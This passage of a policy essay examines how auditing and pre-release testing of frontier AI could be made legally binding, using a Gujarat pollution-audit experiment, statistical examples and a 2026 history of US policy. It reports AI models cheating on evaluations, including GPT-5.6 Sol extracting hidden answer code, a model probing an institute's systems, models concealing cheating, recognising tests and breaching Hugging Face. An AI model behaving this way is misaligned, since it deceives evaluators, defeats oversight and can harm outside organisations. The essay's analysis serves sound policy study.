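Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories whose auditors worked under the old terms, which let the researchers check the auditors' reports. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, these auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a factory would pass without standing out.

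| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more pollution at the factories where they had been assigned and paid independently. The same auditors became more honest when a factory could no longer dismiss them and someone might check their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

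Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because they introduced most of them together. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, just when their pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor.

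This supports Apollo Research's old worry about developers choosing their own auditors, and the idea of paying evaluators from a common pool. But it suggests that a pool alone would do little. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their auditors, and neither requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which is closer to the Gujarat re-checks.

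### What made the factories clean up

To see whether more honest reports led to less pollution, the researchers measured it at the factories again about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new terms than at the others, where a standard deviation reflects how widely readings vary between factories. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate falls by about half if the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

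The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest. The researchers connect this with the fact that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Factories slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report, and on average they did little to clean up.

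The regulator was already imposing these penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and had the water or electricity cut off at about one in ten. The experiment therefore shows that honest audits reduced harm where a regulator was already willing to act on bad results, and mostly among the factories with the most to lose. It doesn't show that honest audits reduce harm on their own.

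The researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, in which inspectors visited some factories more often. In 2018 they reported that the extra visits had little effect on emissions. The pattern of penalties helps to explain why, since the regulator is unlikely to act when an extra visit finds a factory slightly over the limit, and the factory therefore has no new reason to spend money on filters.

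Before the reform, weak reporting and weak enforcement reinforced each other. The regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to act on and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Factory owners then asked the courts to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them. They lost, although their complaint had some merit. Requiring the regulator to act on audit results would not have been enough to fix the system, because auditors were reporting many illegal readings as legal.

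For AI, this is a reason to set good terms for outside testing before tying heavy consequences to the results, or at least at the same time. If a bad result could stop a launch, a developer that chose its own evaluator would have even more reason to look for a lenient one.

### Online platforms that must answer their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024), the Act requires very large online platforms to undergo regular independent audits of whether they apply their own content moderation policies. Under Article 37, a platform must also respond to the auditor's recommendations and give reasons for any it doesn't carry out.

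This is a mild duty to respond, similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. A platform can disagree with a criticism, but it has to take a public position on each one, which makes criticisms harder to ignore quietly. Like the Illinois audit, the check on moderation depends on how demanding the platform's own policies are, so a platform that promises little can easily comply.

This law is much harder to learn from than Gujarat. It applies to all very large platforms at once, so they can't be compared with similar platforms that don't have the duty. A platform that fixes a problem after an audit may be responding to the auditor, to the European Commission's wider powers under the same law, or to its advertisers. The law is a useful model for writing a duty to answer, but so far it provides little evidence that such a duty makes people safer.

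### Do mandates lead companies to do the minimum?

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues wrote guidelines for policymakers warning that companies do only the minimum when a law requires an assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

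Several of these cases support the argument. Under the old terms in Gujarat, the law required only an audit report, and factories bought one for less than an honest audit would have cost. Even under the new terms, factories just above the pollution limit made no clear effort to get below it. In New York, many employers may have done nothing.

But Responsible Care was voluntary, and its members also did no more than the minimum. They adopted a programme of a hundred good practices and then improved no faster than companies that had promised nothing. A company that wants to look responsible at low cost can do so with or without a law. So the tendency O'Shaughnessy describes is real, but a weak argument for relying on voluntary audits instead.

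Comparing the two halves of the Gujarat experiment is more informative, because factories in both had the same legal duty to submit an audit. The minimum was more demanding in one half, where a factory could no longer satisfy the law with a false report from an auditor of its choice. Companies that do only the minimum can still become much safer if the minimum is demanding and someone checks it.

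The argument is strongest for help that a law can't require, such as OpenAI's weekly work with UK AISI on unfinished safeguards. A company could comply with an audit law without offering such help, and the law might even discourage it if lawyers began to vet everything engineers told evaluators. The cases here don't test that possibility, because none involves an industry where close voluntary cooperation came before a legal duty. The risk is a reason to write the law as a minimum and to avoid punishing developers for weaknesses they disclose early and fix, but it doesn't justify having no legal minimum.

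### Where AI differs

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A regulator can watch five companies closely, so they can't go unnoticed among many others as New York's employers could. But an evaluator that offends one of five possible clients loses a large part of its market, so the pressure to please clients may be stronger than it was in Gujarat. Random assignment would also help less if only two or three evaluators could do the work.

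*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems in high-risk industries to learn when governments do the auditing themselves. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. Governments tend to be more involved when the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify.

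Frontier AI fits all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors handle much of the rest under public supervision. They also want regulators to link audit results to enforcement. This would be expensive, and they estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Their comparison shows how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which arrangements kept people safest.

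AI systems also change faster than textile factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer adjusts a model or the software around it. They recommend that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a new release or a serious accident prompt a new review. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is poorly suited to tracking such changes, but it can still examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

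Re-checking should be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and safeguards that an evaluator tested. Someone else can then repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. When the engineers in Gujarat returned to a factory, it might have been burning different fuel or making a different product. Repeating an AI test requires the developer to keep the copy and let a second tester use it, which a law could require at fairly low cost.

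A second tester would still need a standard to compare the result with. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a standard way to measure them. AI has no agreed limits of this kind, and people still dispute how far measurements of AI systems can be trusted.

The last difference, how often the harm occurs, may be the hardest to overcome. Researchers could judge the Gujarat reform because pollution happens every day and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. King and Lenox also studied routine emissions and left out accidents, which are too rare to indicate much about how well a company is run. The worst harms that AI evaluators worry about are rarer still. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, that might be because audits worked, the danger was smaller than people feared, or people were lucky.

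An AI audit law will therefore need other measures of success, and lawmakers should choose them before it takes effect. They could count how often a surprise re-test confirms what the first evaluator reported, how many known jailbreaks still work a month after a developer says it has fixed them, and how often a bad result changes a launch. These counts don't measure the harm itself, but each could reveal that the audit system had become as ineffective as Gujarat's was before the reform.

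## Are the results reliable enough for a law to act on?

A law might require developers to hold back any model that does badly in a test. It would then fail to stop dangerous models that the test misses, and it would deprive the public of useful products when the test wrongly flags safe ones. Someone can therefore agree that developers have poor incentives and still object that the tests aren't good enough to trigger a binding rule. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of result.

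### Why a pass proves little

When a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test result as a lower bound. The model can do at least what the testers saw, but how much more it can do is unknown.

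In CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common kind of software flaw. When a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who relied on the 5% figure would have thought the model almost useless to an attacker.

Computing power matters in the same way. Testers usually cap how many tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, it may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the institute raised its cap from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest ones first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so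 a fixed cap understates their abilities more than it did those of older models.

More computing power doesn't always improve a model's results. On a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within the amount it is usually given. UK AISI is trying to define the minimum amount needed for an informative test by checking whether a model's results have stopped rising. A law could require this check before a developer cites a low score as evidence of safety, although better tools or further training might still raise the score.

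The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how fully tests can reveal what a model can do, and it doesn't treat a pass as a safety certificate. A British law that automatically cleared every model that passed would put more trust in the tests than the government's own testers do.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the problem of missed dangers into mathematical form. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, which is a large simplification, and judge a model by the highest level that any test detects. Let y* be a threshold for action, y the model's true level, and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The chance of noticing that the model has crossed the threshold is then:

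1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The chance that tests catch a model over the threshold depends on how far over it is and how sensitive the tests are in that range. For example, if the sensitivity is 1 throughout, the tests have a 30% chance of catching a model 0.36 units over the threshold and an 80% chance of catching one 1.6 units over. With weak tests, developers could release several models above the threshold before anyone noticed. To limit this delay, Bova and colleagues recommend building tests for more severe dangers as well as for those just within reach of current models.

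### Scores that depend on how testers count cheating

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

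| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law had required extra precautions above 40 hours, the model would have been exempt under METR's usual method but not under the other two. Lawmakers could choose the method in advance so that everyone got the same answer, but that answer might still be wrong.

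Long tasks are also scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. UK AISI had a similar problem in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all the longest tasks in one of its hacking suites. None would take a person more than 12 hours, so the institute couldn't tell how much more the models could do.

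METR still judged, based on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This is a good reason for a law to require a reasoned judgement from evaluators rather than a single score. But the other scores came from OpenAI, which also had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its report as robust formal oversight.

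Other evaluators have also caught models cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model was given a hacking task that a set-up fault had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when the institute asked them afterwards.

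Undetected cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a law shouldn't treat even an apparent success as proof of capability until someone has checked how the model achieved it. UK AISI reads its test records to look for cheating, and as far as it knows, none has inflated its published results. These checks take time, which evaluators often lack before a launch.

### Models that recognise tests

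*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models exploit loopholes in tests, and they now more often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of past interactions and asked which were tests. All 12 did well above chance, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers outperformed that developer's older ones.

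A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, compared with its predecessor, identified tests much more often when asked but raised the possibility less often unprompted.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when instructed to, but it found no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. A model that does adjust its behaviour could look safer than it is, because it expects someone to check, or more dangerous than it is, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The second is one possible explanation for GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

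Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, probably because the model recognised tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused for this reason to assess a frontier model, which had often written that it was being tested. Li and colleagues recommend the more modest precaution of reporting a test's results together with how easily models recognise the test.

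Even good behaviour in a test can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment test can't rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

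### The example with weaker tests

The earlier example had 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. Holding back any model gives up a benefit of 10, and releasing a dangerous one causes society harm of 100. The table shows how a worse test changes the value of a rule to hold back flagged models.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged, out of 100 | Safe models flagged, out of 900 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Value of the rule per model |
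|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80 | 90 | 47% | 6.3 |
| Catches only 30% of dangerous models | 30 | 90 | 25% | 1.8 |
| Wrongly flags half of safe models | 80 | 450 | 15% | 2.7 |
| Both faults | 30 | 450 | 6% | −1.8 |

A test that catches only 30% of dangerous models lets through 50 more of them than the original. Each harms society by 100 and benefits it by 10, so the total loss is 4,500, or 4.5 for each of the 1,000 models. A test that wrongly flags half of the safe models stops 360 more of them, each with a benefit of 10, for a loss of 3,600, or 3.6 per model. The loss from missing one dangerous model is nine times the loss from stopping one safe model, but there are nine times as many safe models.

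With both faults, a flagged model is less likely to be dangerous than one that passes, and the rule does more harm than good.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% were dangerous, a rule based on the original test would stop 99 safe models for every 8 dangerous ones, and society would lose about 0.3 per model. The test would then be too unreliable to justify holding models back, but it could still justify a cheaper response. If the rule instead required the earlier fix, which costs 3 and removes 90% of the harm, society would gain about 0.4 per model.

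### Making developers defend their tests

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, propose that the law require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Three of these concern models that already exist:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task that the test represents.
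- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's abilities.

Another seven assumptions concern forecasts about future models. One is that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones and serve as a warning. Developers would publish their assumptions and the reasons for them where it was safe to do so, and outside experts would review them. Development would have to stop if evaluations showed a high enough probability of danger, or if the reviewers found the reasons inadequate.

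This deals well with the weakness of negative results. Reviewers of GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score, for example, could have asked whether anyone had tried better tools. Until the developer had a good answer, it couldn't have used the score to argue that the model was safe.

The proposal is also so strict that, taken literally, it could halt work on any frontier model that might pose a serious risk of causing harm on its own, even if the model's tests found nothing wrong. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse, because evaluators only have to find what human attackers could find. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators would need to draw out nearly everything it can do, and it is unclear how anyone could show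 that they had.

Someone who thinks the risk is that serious may welcome this result. But lawmakers who want a moratorium should vote for one openly instead of creating it through a disclosure rule. A milder law could keep the declaration and the outside review, and require more testing or tighter limits on access when the justification is weak.

### Matching the response to the evidence

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the evidence needed for a decision should depend on how severe an error would be, who it would harm, whether it could be reversed, and what alternatives exist. The numbers in the example roughly illustrate how this might work.

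The fix costs 3 and prevents 90 of the 100 units of harm a dangerous model would cause, so it is worth requiring when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 3%. Holding the model back costs 10 and prevents all 100 units, so it is better than releasing the model unfixed when that chance is above 10%. If the fix is available, holding the model back is better only above 70%, because it costs 7 more than the fix and prevents only the last 10 units of harm.

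A second test can help to choose between holding a flagged model back and relying on the fix. If an equally accurate second test also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 47% to about 88%, and society should hold it back. If the second test clears the model, the chance falls to about 16%, and the fix is enough. These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors. The second test would add much less if the model recognised both as tests, or if both used too little computing power.

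Real evaluations rarely give such precise probabilities, but a law could still demand stronger evidence for more costly responses.

| Legal duty | Cost if the finding is wrong | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the result | Staff time and perhaps unfair publicity | A credible finding, even if the developer disputes it |
| Correct the fault and retest | Engineering work and a short delay | A fault that another tester can reproduce |
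| Restrict access | Lost sales, and customers without useful abilities | A demonstrated dangerous ability, and safeguards that nobody has confirmed |
| Prohibit release | All the benefits of the model | Several kinds of evidence of severe danger, and no lesser measure that would control it |

Even METR's unstable figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would justify a legal duty for OpenAI to explain them. A regulator could have asked the company which estimate it believed and why.

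A legal duty to correct and retest works well for jailbreaks. A working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, even when people dispute how much the failure matters, as they did with Fable 5. Another tester can repeat the attack after the repair, but this can't show that no other jailbreak exists. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a law that required a model to have none before release would probably block every model.

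Restricting access makes sense when a model has shown a dangerous ability in a simulation and nobody knows how well it would do against real defences, because the developer can widen access later if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. A developer can't undo the release of a model that anyone can download, so the law should require more evidence of safety first.

A ban needs the strongest evidence when milder measures would work, but waiting for near-certainty could be a serious mistake when they wouldn't. In the example without a fix, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify holding a model back, and if the harm were ten times as large, 1% would be enough. Because the evidence may change, a ban should be temporary, with set conditions for ending it.

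### When a test is inconclusive

The law also has to say who bears the burden of proof when evaluators can't reach a conclusion, which is a political question as well as a technical one. If a developer may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous, the developer benefits from giving evaluators too little time and access. But if the developer has to prove the model is safe, even an honest developer may never be able to.

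Under a sensible law, the consequences of an inconclusive test would depend on why it was inconclusive. If the developer allowed only three days for testing or withheld a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, it should have to delay release until the evaluator has had adequate time and access, since it can end the delay by cooperating. If the evaluator was short of staff or built a faulty test, the developer shouldn't have to wait indefinitely, so the law could set a deadline and require the evaluator or regulator to give reasons for any extension.

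Sometimes nobody could have obtained a clear answer with current methods. In the example, an uninformative test leaves the chance of danger at 10%. That is enough to justify the fix, but society does equally well whether it holds the model back or releases it unfixed. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers voluntarily added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A law could make stronger safeguards the default response to an inconclusive test, along with a delay for the most severe dangers.

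Better evidence may become available only after release. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing, legally based evaluation because one-off tests reveal little about how a system performs in real use. US government guidance already tells federal agencies to test their own high-impact AI systems under realistic conditions before using them and to keep monitoring them afterwards. A law on frontier models could similarly allow a restricted release for a fixed period and require new evidence before the developer widened access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also recommends stronger safeguards after release to deal with models that recognise tests.

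This approach suits misuse by customers better than it suits a model that might act against its developer. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could escape control during training or internal use, before anyone outside the company had access. If tests can't determine whether a model poses that danger, the law should limit what the model can do inside the company as well as who can buy it.

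## Do evaluations help such laws to pass, or delay them?

Alfour thinks voluntary evaluations make a testing law less likely to pass. Apollo Research and several readers who replied to his post think the evaluations make it more likely. Most of these people want stricter rules, so they disagree mainly about what persuades politicians.

### The case that evaluations delay laws

Alfour believes that evaluations have become the main project for people who want to work between AI research and policy. He would rather see the money and time spent on evaluations go to campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If he is right, evaluators take funds and recruits away from those campaigns even when their tests are good.

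He also thinks evaluators reassure people who ought to be worried. In his experience, others take evaluators' silence about human extinction as a sign from neutral experts that the danger isn't urgent. One reader who thought the post overstated its case still agreed with part of this, saying that an official who barely follows AI may relax on hearing that a certain model can't cause a catastrophe yet, and later wish that someone had pushed harder.

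Alfour's other political objection is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is and when it might happen. Alfour argues that if experts can reasonably disagree about whether a research programme will kill everyone, the companies should have to prove that it won't. Evaluators instead let development continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous.

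A reader replied that evaluators didn't create this arrangement. In countries such as Britain and the US, companies may do what the law doesn't forbid, so anyone who wants a new rule has to persuade legislators to pass it. The reader compared AI with American medicines, which companies once sold without proving anything. Companies didn't have to prove both that a drug was safe and that it worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster.

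That answers who must persuade the legislature, but Alfour also cares about what the eventual law requires. Testing is compatible with a law that puts the burden of proof on either side. A developer that had to prove its model safe would still need test results as evidence, and Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would require it to defend those results.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would divide the burden between developers and the government. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to test a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

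### What evaluators gain from laws and headlines

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks good AI laws will depend on evaluations, but fears that evaluators are losing the credibility they will need. The same funders often support both evaluators and supposedly independent policy groups that want the law to require evaluations. Opponents can therefore accuse those groups of lobbying to bring income to their sister organisations. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill.

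This kind of overlap still exists. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, advises California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and one of its writers is from Transluce, which evaluates models. They disclose this, and their advice may well be right, but an opponent could use the connection against them.

Leicht would make evaluators ordinary companies that sell a technical service, and let government institutes and other bodies with no stake in the business decide when to use them. This would separate testers from campaigners, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company that sells evaluations would profit directly from a law that made developers buy them.

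He also thinks evaluators have reasons to produce dramatic findings about capability. Journalists and social media users reward a frightening new ability, and developers may welcome the attention because it also makes their model look impressive. Careful measurements of a model's tendencies attract less interest. A model that schemes in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in half. Sceptics can then reply that the testers told the model to misbehave, and that dispute makes it hard to agree on a legal threshold.

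Leicht worries most that people will get used to doing nothing about alarming results. Each time a developer releases a model after such a result and no disaster follows, the next alarm becomes easier to dismiss. He expected opponents of regulation to cite OpenAI's o1 model as an example. He wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, so that people can later check whether the warnings were false alarms.

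### The case that evaluations prepare the way

One of Alfour's readers described regulation as a chicken-and-egg problem, because legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. They could instead create a powerful agency and let it work out the methods later, but that takes more political will, and the agency might become slow and ineffective. Another reader thought it would be easier to make an existing arrangement compulsory than to invent a new one.

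The texts of the new rules partly support this. The EU's Code of Practice and the FRONTIER Act both make allowances for a shortage of qualified evaluators, and both would achieve little without organisations that already know how to test models. This shows that such laws need evaluators to work, but not that evaluators helped them to pass.

Legislators can also rely on a government agency instead of outside testers, as Gottheimer's bill does with the National Security Agency. Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

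The reasoning behind California's SB 53 applies the groundwork argument to disclosure, since what developers disclose now is supposed to help legislators write better rules later. Singer and colleagues trace the law's "trust but verify" approach to the earlier *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They hope Congress will treat California's experience as a real-world experiment.

SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which supports the idea that one modest law makes the next easier to pass. It doesn't yet support the idea that disclosed test results improve later laws. Illinois passed its law only about six months after SB 53's duties began, too soon for them to have produced much evidence, and probably copied the design because it was available and politically acceptable.

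### Did Claude Mythos Preview change American policy?

In 2026 the US government moved from opposing AI regulation to seeking tests before release. On 20 March the Trump administration published a legislative framework that largely left AI companies alone. On 7 April Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* By early May the White House was considering a review of new models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* described this as a reversal.

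The order of events would be weak evidence by itself, but officials also named Mythos as the cause of their alarm. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light". Officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. Vice President JD Vance grew more worried after a White House briefing and then phoned the heads of the leading AI companies. *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that he warned them that models like Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments were not ready for.

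The test results behind this alarm came from the developer. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic's testers had used Mythos to find critical flaws that normally only the world's best hackers could find. The company limited the release for this reason and briefed senior officials across the government beforehand.

As far as outsiders can tell, the government's own assessments came after the alarm and didn't cause it. About two weeks after the announcement, the main US cyber defence agency, CISA, still had no access to Mythos. In early May the White House was still trying to assess how well the model could hack, according to *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (Gökmen, 2026). Another agency may have tested Mythos in secret, and nobody has reported what evidence Vance's briefing contained.

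The episode therefore supports Apollo's prediction that a demonstration of hacking could persuade officials, but it provides little evidence that outside evaluators are needed to produce one. It also counts somewhat against Leicht, because officials took this result seriously even after years of worrying results followed by ordinary releases. They may have done so because Anthropic gave up sales over it. Holding a model back is a clearer signal than a paragraph in a system card, and it comes close to the plain recommendation Leicht asked for.

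Mythos was not the only cause. Gökmen also relays an Axios report that work on the testing framework had begun before the model's release. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that by late May a White House team had spent months negotiating more oversight. GZERO Media mentions polls showing growing public distrust of AI, and anger about data centres and energy bills. Some officials already had a plan, and Mythos probably made it more urgent and won it powerful allies such as Bessent.

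Making pre-release model sharing voluntary didn't overcome opposition to a US executive order on AI. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes the order, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. Under it, developers could have voluntarily shared models with the government up to 90 days before release, with no penalties and no licensing. Trump called off the signing after a last-minute call from his AI adviser, David Sacks. He said he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to weaken the US in its competition with China (Insider.gr, *Εκτελεστικό διάταγμα Τραμπ για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*).

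Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, then pressed Trump to sign a reduced version of the order, which he did on 2 June. The new version shortened the testing period to 30 days. The finding had kept senior officials on the telephone for days, and it led to a voluntary scheme. The order expressly ruled out using the scheme to require licences.

### Did the summer's accidents matter more?

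OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. The breach began in a test, but it affected politics differently from a test result because it had a real victim. Raw Story reports that it deepened officials' fears of models operating outside human control. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In Britain, Chi Onwurah cited the breach when she questioned the voluntary system.

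The link to particular bills is less clear. Representatives introduced two important ones on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the idea came before the breach. When Representative Jay Obernolte presented the bill, he said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that Congress had to keep pace. Neither he nor a cosponsor cited any particular evaluation in the statements that Ripon Advance published.

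The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast presents the breach as the reason for the bill, but its evidence is mainly the timing. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. If the sponsors had written the bill in response to the breach, they would probably have made sure the bill covered it. They may have already had most of the text ready and taken the breach as an opportunity to introduce it.

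On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the requests included independent assessment and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations. Six days later, Lehane backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that the company had never supported a federal mandate of this kind before.

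The breach can't explain all of this. In June, OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* already supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the bill that became the Illinois audit law. The company had begun to accept state regulation before the breach, and in September it mainly changed its position on Congress.

Lehane gave a different reason for OpenAI's new support for some California bills, the "recent jump in capabilities". He also pointed to GPT-6 Astra's abilities, and to research in which AI agents completed tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. These findings came from OpenAI's own tests, so by its own account ordinary results did influence its policy. He didn't name Hugging Face, but he proposed that a developer give prompt notice if its model breaks through another organisation's security during development or evaluation, which closely describes what had happened there.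 The accident probably shaped OpenAI's proposals, even if it wasn't the main reason for them.

OpenAI had commercial reasons too. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer assessments under consistent federal standards, and the FRONTIER Act would override many state rules. A company that already pays for outside testing also gains if the law makes its rivals do the same.

For the other companies, the evidence is mostly timing. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the heads of leading developers committed to outside evaluators after the summer's attacks, but it doesn't quote any of them giving the attacks as the reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the station that lawmakers had for several years been coming to agree that developers should test AI before release. In a spring survey by the Carnegie Endowment, about three in four Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models.

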